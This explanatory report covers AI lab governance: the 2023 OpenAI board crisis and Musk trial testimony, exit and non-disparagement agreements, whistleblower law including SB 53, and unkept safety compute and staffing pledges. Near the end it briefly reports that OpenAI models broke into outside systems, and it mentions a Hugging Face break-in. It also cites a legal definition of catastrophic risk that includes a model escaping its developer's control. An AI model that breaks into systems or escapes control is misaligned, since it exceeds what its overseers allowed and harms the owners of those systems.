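On 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day. Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft and other investors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. The process left the board poorly prepared to defend its decision to others, though its flaws don't make the allegations false.

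Murati soon began working for Altman's return. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to explain the firing more fully. Toner remembered her as "remarkably passive" and uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said. Both accounts may be right, since Murati could have thought that Altman was a bad manager but that firing him was a worse mistake.

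Within days, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati's signature was first. The employees wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company".

Many of them also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let employees sell shares worth millions. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Farrow and Marantz also report that colleagues called people who hesitated to sign and pleaded with them. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but poor evidence of their views on his honesty or on safety, about which the board had told them almost nothing.

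Sutskever also signed, and said in his deposition that he had come to believe OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to Heath, but testified that he was not concerned about losing them. He also described a meeting at which executives told the board that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was definitely not such a case.

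Toner's position followed from the duty that OpenAI's founders had given the board. The staff letter exposed a weakness in that arrangement, because the directors could put the mission before the company but could not stop researchers from leaving for Microsoft, which had not promised to put the mission first.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

The depositions confirm that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei on the weekend after the firing. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the merger. He did not know which side had approached the other.

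He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly denied this after his deposition came out. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that the other directors had not favoured a merger either. In her own deposition, she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

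The two accounts are closer than they first seem, because considering an option is not quite the same as supporting it. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's former connection with Open Philanthropy, the organisation associated with Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The lawyer hinted that people friendly to Anthropic had wanted Altman removed. The testimony gives that theory little support, since Sutskever had been thinking about the removal for a year and was the director most unhappy about the merger.

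### Altman's return and the outside review

Altman returned on condition that most of the directors who had fired him left. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation of the allegations.

Altman helped choose the people who would oversee the investigation. During the crisis, he texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and "bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified that she had earlier worried about Taylor's deference to Altman. Sutskever, however, had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

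The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the firing had not arisen from concerns about product safety. No dangerous product prompted the firing, but the summary's statement about safety leaves out the directors' doubts about what Altman had told them on safety reviews. OpenAI did not publish the findings in full. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the public never learned what had really happened.

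The jury in Musk's case could not rely on the review either. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want a second trial about the quality of the investigation.

Sutskever testified that he left OpenAI in May 2024 because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, the same year to do what he called a new and different kind of research. He may have had other reasons for leaving, but his testimony is not evidence that he resigned in protest over safety.

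### The trial of Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He brought safety into the case by arguing that a for-profit company could not be trusted with AI. OpenAI answered that Musk had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports.

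| Witness | Connection with OpenAI | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director in 2023 | Runs a rival lab and still owns OpenAI shares |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer in 2023 | Co-founded another AI company |
| Helen Toner | Director in 2023 | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
| Tasha McCauley | Director in 2023 | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
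| Rosie Campbell | Safety employee until 2024 | Left after OpenAI closed her team |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director | Works for Musk's Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Defendant |

Sutskever's shares in OpenAI make his criticism more believable, because he stood to lose money if it damaged the company. At the trial, he valued the shares at about $7 billion, according to Republic World. He had said earlier, in his deposition, that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

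The judge excluded much of the argument about safety. She allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks, but not that the risks might be catastrophic. She also excluded a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive, almost certainly Leike, explained his departure. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, and a post cannot be cross-examined. The jury therefore did not see the best-known public complaint about OpenAI's safety culture.

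Campbell, who had worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research towards products while she was there. She was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. That date is almost certainly wrong for Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. OpenAI closed her AGI readiness team that October, so the report probably conflates the two closures.

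Campbell's cross-examination also helped OpenAI. She accepted that developing commercial AI takes enormous computing power, though she added that the mission didn't necessarily need it. She also said that Musk's lab, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, but described this opinion as speculative. Musk's side had called her, so this concession is more credible than it would have been from a witness friendly to OpenAI. But OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still fall short of its promises.

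The two former directors' testimony was harsher. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" as others copied him. Toner told the court that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no settled way to test their safety. She said the safety panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests a limited improvement.

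Murati said in her recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She said the problems continued after his return, and that he was slow to make decisions, avoided controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear. Her complaint fits Altman's description of himself as someone who avoided conflict better than it fits a deliberate plan to evade safety checks. The difference may not matter much to a board that depends on accurate information.

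### Altman's defence and the verdict

According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He argued that only a for-profit company could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI. He also said that Musk had sought a controlling stake and wanted control to pass to his children after his death. OpenAI's founders had believed that no one person should control AGI.

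Lopatto (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent more than ten minutes reading out the names of people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, including the Amodeis, before the judge told him to move on. Several of these people had worked together or compared notes, so their accounts are not entirely independent. Sutskever's memo, for instance, repeated much of what Murati had told him.

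Musk's own record weakened his case as a defender of safety. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) report that he conceded the profit motive could undermine safety at xAI too. The judge allowed only limited questions on the subject and excluded the safety details of particular products, so the court did not examine either company's models.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The main claim, for breach of charitable trust, had a three-year limit. OpenAI argued that the limit had passed because Musk stopped his direct donations in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to Daily Journal, Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on investors' profits.

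AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict as her own and dismissed the claims. The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and nobody had asked them to rule on its safety record. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI's safety reviews were sound or turn the testimony cited by its critics into findings of the court. Musk said he would appeal. If he won on timing, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor, which it could do without deciding whether the company's models were safe.

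## Exit agreements and whistleblower protection

A few former OpenAI employees testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Until May 2024, however, the company pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and while that promise was in force, a former employee's silence was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike left. Vox, where Piper worked, published the documents five days later.

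A departing employee received a letter saying they had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Vested equity is the stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at a startup it can be worth far more than the salary.

The release went well beyond a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after Piper's articles, quotes its main terms. The employee agreed not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

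In a normal severance deal, the company pays for such promises with money the employee would not otherwise get, but OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

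When one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat. It wrote that he would be excluded from future tender offers, which are occasional opportunities to sell shares in a private company for cash. Shares that nobody can sell are worth little, so this threat was nearly as strong as the first, and OpenAI could carry it out without formally cancelling anything.

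Both threats relied on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. These documents allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and decide who could take part in tender offers. The threat to equity dated from 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. People who left the nonprofit before then had signed similar promises but had no equity to lose.

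The documents show what OpenAI demanded but not how many people stayed silent because of it. One former employee, who later worked at METR, the nonprofit that would investigate the Hugging Face break-in, signed the exit agreement without expecting the clause to cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later advised that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. In this person's experience, the clause did less to keep researchers quiet than ordinary confidentiality agreements and the labs' ability to make life harder for their colleagues and collaborators. An unenforceable clause can still frighten people, since few can afford to test it in court.

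### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, and part of his job was to forecast AI progress. According to a *New York Times* report in the NZ Herald, he had once predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent.

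He said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the Deployment Safety Board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time guarding against risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and told his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

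Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He stood to lose equity that he valued at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a figure of about $2 million. Piper first reported that he had given up the equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both statements can be right, because Kokotajlo left expecting to lose the equity and OpenAI then promised not to take it.

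His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, since few people would risk most of their savings for a belief they did not hold, but it is not evidence that his forecasts were right. Even after refusing, he was not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

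The signatures made these explanations harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff to release their claims or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

Altman may have signed the incorporation documents without reading every clause his lawyers drafted. At best, he did not notice that he was giving OpenAI the power to cancel its critics' equity. Kwon's position is more awkward because the threat in his letter was in plain language. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

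After the apology, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. The exception probably covers Anthropic's founders, who had a mutual non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message former staff received on 23 May, in which OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units".

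The release was inconsistent. In some emails, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Someone who had worked there in 2017 received a different email, which lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses and left the confidentiality clause in place. This person therefore asked OpenAI's HR department for permission before mentioning the release in public. It was also unclear whether an email was enough, since the agreement required both sides to sign any change.

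*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released when the paper appeared, and it concludes from this that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. That may be right, but the secrecy clause could also explain the low number.

OpenAI was also vague about tender offers. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and the company didn't expect this to change. Piper wanted a commitment, rather than a forecast, that OpenAI wouldn't exclude anyone from the offers for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

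### Anthropic's severance agreements

A few weeks later, in an online discussion, a critic of Anthropic alleged that the company had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But he acknowledged that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

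McCandlish wrote that Anthropic's routine use of non-disparagement terms conflicted with its mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June, shortly after the reports about OpenAI. He said that anyone who had signed was now free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, published the wording of his exit agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had accepted a cash payment and had no equity that the company could threaten. He and Anthropic promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about each other and to keep the agreement's existence secret. Nanda could still report crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities, and make disclosures that British whistleblower law protects. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer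 to advise him.

These terms were much milder than OpenAI's. Nanda could have turned down the money without losing anything he had already earned, though he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak. But the terms were just as secret, and Anthropic's first explanation of the secrecy was inaccurate. McCandlish had written that some previous agreements were "unclear" about whether people could disclose them, but Nanda's clearly prohibited it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critique of Anthropic, repeats a charge that this was "a straightforward lie". McCandlish may not have known what every agreement contained. When pressed, he wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential one.

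Anthropic released Nanda from both promises when he asked. He then said he had nothing very disparaging to say about the company, and that his biggest criticism was its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

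The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. First, companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. Second, they would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, they would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets. Fourth, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

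The fourth request is the most contentious because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that someone with poor judgement would publish details that help a rival or an attacker. The signatories partly addressed this objection by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said that current employees feared retaliation. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only signatory working at a lab who gave his name, and he was still under his secret agreement with Anthropic. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, endorsed the letter.

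OpenAI responded that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline meets only a small part of the second request, since the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would disappear if they could not speak without retribution.

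### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July urging the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* adds that the whistleblowers wanted OpenAI to hand over every contract with a non-disclosure agreement.

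Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC, and required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

Contract terms that discourage whistleblowing can break the law even if a company never enforces them. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR for the wording of a confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to correct it. So OpenAI's promise to change its exit agreements was not a complete defence. The SEC could also decide most of the case by reading the contracts, without establishing what Altman knew.

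The SEC complaint against OpenAI was about access to a financial regulator, not whether any model was dangerous. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) presents it as a matter of employees' freedom to share concerns about AI technology. That fairly describes the motive, but the SEC's rule protects people who report possible breaches of securities law. A safety researcher could rely on the rule if OpenAI had misled investors about a risk, but not simply because the risk was large.

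Senator Charles Grassley (2024), a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced. He also asked how many employees had asked permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure. The answers would help show whether the consent requirement had stopped any disclosures.

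### Whom the law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53* addresses the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), and covers companies that train the largest AI models. These companies may not punish covered employees for reporting "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or make contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, even if the company has broken no law.

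Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias, exploitation and most other present harms fall outside this definition.

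Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. Legislators had removed contractors from the protections to address opposition, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed.

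SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or independent organisations, so Tomek Korbak could not have relied on it for his messages to METR. An exit agreement that barred a safety researcher from warning the attorney general would now be illegal in California, but SB 53 does not forbid agreements that bar public criticism.

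In court, an employee covered by SB 53 has to show that their report was probably a contributing factor in their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule could determine the outcome of disputes such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's, where the company holds most of the records.

The European Union protects more people, but mainly against retaliation for reporting breaches of the law. From August 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. People may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. This provision resembles the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter. A breach includes conduct that defeats the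 purpose of the rules, so an employee does not always have to identify a plain violation.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if the conduct involved is legal. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Whistleblower Network News was still asking readers to demand its passage.

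### Company reporting policies

Under SB 53, a lab that earns more than $500 million a year must let covered employees report dangers internally and anonymously. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

That last rule addresses a weakness of internal channels. In 2024 an Anthropic employee explained that reports to the company's anonymous line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy went to McCandlish, who oversaw the policy, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. An employee with a complaint about Dario Amodei would have had to take it to one of his cofounders or to his sister. The employee who described the system said he would suggest adding another director.

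Outsiders can judge such arrangements only if companies publish them. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the reports about its exit agreements. Other labs may have published theirs since. Publishing a policy is only modest evidence of good practice, since the disputed dismissals of October 2026 happened at OpenAI after it had published its own.

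### A lawful risk under each law

Suppose a safety tester at a large lab finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The managers plan to release it with safeguards the tester considers too weak, and no American law forbids the release. The tester wants to warn a public authority without losing their job.

| Law | Would it protect the tester? |
|---|---|
| California's older whistleblower law | No, because it covers reports of suspected violations of law |
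| SB 53 | Yes, for a report to the attorney general or a federal authority |
| SEC rule | Only if the lab may also have broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors |
| EU directive | For a tester in the EU, if the weak safeguards breach the AI Act or defeat its purpose |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passed it |

The European answer is less certain than it looks, because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Safeguards that are lawful in California could therefore breach the Act, and to be protected, the tester would need only reasonable grounds to believe that they did.

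California's SB 53 would not protect the tester if they gave the same findings to a newspaper, even after the attorney general had ignored them. It also would not protect them for warning that the model encourages vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves, because that is not one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk. And it would not protect a data worker at an outsourcing firm who found the same weapons advice while rating the model's answers, whomever they told.

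## Promises of staff, computing power and pauses, and what was delivered

No American law sets how much an AI lab must spend on safety or when it must stop training a model, so outsiders have to rely on the labs' promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised computing power for its Superalignment team, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both promises were specific enough to compare with what the companies later did.

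### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Alignment researchers have to train and run large models to find out whether a method works, so they need the same chips as everyone else at a lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a particular need for them because it planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the team's work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

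The team received far less than that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said it received an ordinary allocation that OpenAI reassessed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

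According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, the team received less computing power than promised, around 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

That figure is hard to compare with the pledge because OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If its total computing power had then grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team only 2 per cent of the new total. Kahn's sources, however, compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 amount and found nothing close to 20 per cent.

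The schedule was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. An allocation of 1 to 2 per cent breaks the promise under the first two schedules and almost exactly fits the early years of the third, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before the bulk would have been due.

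OpenAI's best defence is that it pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count alignment research done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge. Checking this would require a breakdown of who used OpenAI's chips and for what.

The sources had an interest in the matter, since researchers nearly always want more chips than they get, and they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained publicly about computing power. OpenAI very probably failed to deliver what most readers of the announcement would have expected, although its loose wording makes a breach hard to prove.

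They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to chips got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that is right, the crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because the shortage began while Sutskever, the pledge's main sponsor, was still at work. The team did get some research done, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one.

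### The three dissolved teams

| Team | Dates | Work | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Aligning AI smarter than people | About 25 people moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting and explaining OpenAI's mission | Seven people moved to other teams |

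When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, Altman and Brockman described a different approach to safety, based on rigorously testing the models under development and using the results to guide the next step. It put less weight on theories about much more powerful systems. This approach suits present harms well, but is less suited to the problem OpenAI gave as its reason for setting up the team, that people would be unable to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Tests that rely on human judgement could fail for the same reason.

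Holmes defended the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. OpenAI had moved its safety researchers into its main research division. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate team would. But they no longer have their own budget, or a leader whose job is to defend it.

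When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that the AGI Readiness team's economists would join the company's chief economist, the other members would move to other teams, and some projects would go to the new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had then dissolved that team too and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

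OpenAI described Mission Alignment as a support unit that explained the company's purpose, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. The team did not mainly do technical alignment research, so its closure is much weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment. OpenAI told reporters that this was a routine reorganisation and that the seven employees were doing similar work in new roles, but Data Phoenix notes that it did not say which roles.

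The missing detail matters more than the closures, since a company can dissolve a team and continue the team's work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed could work on similar projects in their new teams. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and that August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But outsiders cannot follow a project through two or three reorganisations to find out whether anyone still works on it.

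The *New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, and a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is embarrassing, but the representative may not have known the term. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is too vague to hold him to.

Altman has defended changing his mind by saying that AI changes extremely quickly. The Decoder gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that he warned against releasing in full. A few years later he was giving the public far more capable models for free. His defence is reasonable for GPT-2, since a lab should revise its fears when it learns they were exaggerated. It does not excuse the shortfall in computing power, because OpenAI never announced that it had found superintelligence to be less dangerous than it had thought.

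### Counting the people who left

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. Goldman named ten who had left, including Leike and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman.

The loss of 14 people from 30 can only be judged against the ordinary rate of turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 67 per cent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 64 per cent at Meta. If OpenAI's staff leave at a steady rate, about one in eight would leave within eight months, or about four people from a group of 30.

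By this rough measure, OpenAI's AGI safety researchers left more than three times as fast as its staff in general. But Kokotajlo was estimating from outside the company, four months after he resigned, and he decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher. He followed one group and did not count anyone hired later. Colleagues also tend to leave together, especially when their team closes. Even so, his estimate of 14 departures would have to be far too high for the two rates to match, since the general rate would predict about four.

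The count does not show why people left. Kokotajlo suspected that most of his colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

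SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have attracted some of these people, but so may its rising share price. If the ratios compare the number of moves, they also partly reflect company size, because a large company has more people who can leave. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, three will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire counted engineers of every kind, so its figures don't measure where safety researchers prefer to work.

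In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost several more people with safety or ethics in their job titles. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, as well as Achiam. Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer also left within about a month, so the departures were not limited to safety and ethics staff. One source told Axios that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders. It was still an awkward time to lose safety leaders, because the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as those models were found to have broken into outside systems.

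### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do, and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards allowed for, and to resume only when the safeguards were adequate. Unlike OpenAI's pledge to provide computing power, this was a promise to hold back development, and it applied whatever competitors did.

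The promise affected at least one product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter third-level safeguards before it had established that the model needed them. But Anthropic had also revised the policy in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without adequate ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the overall risk.

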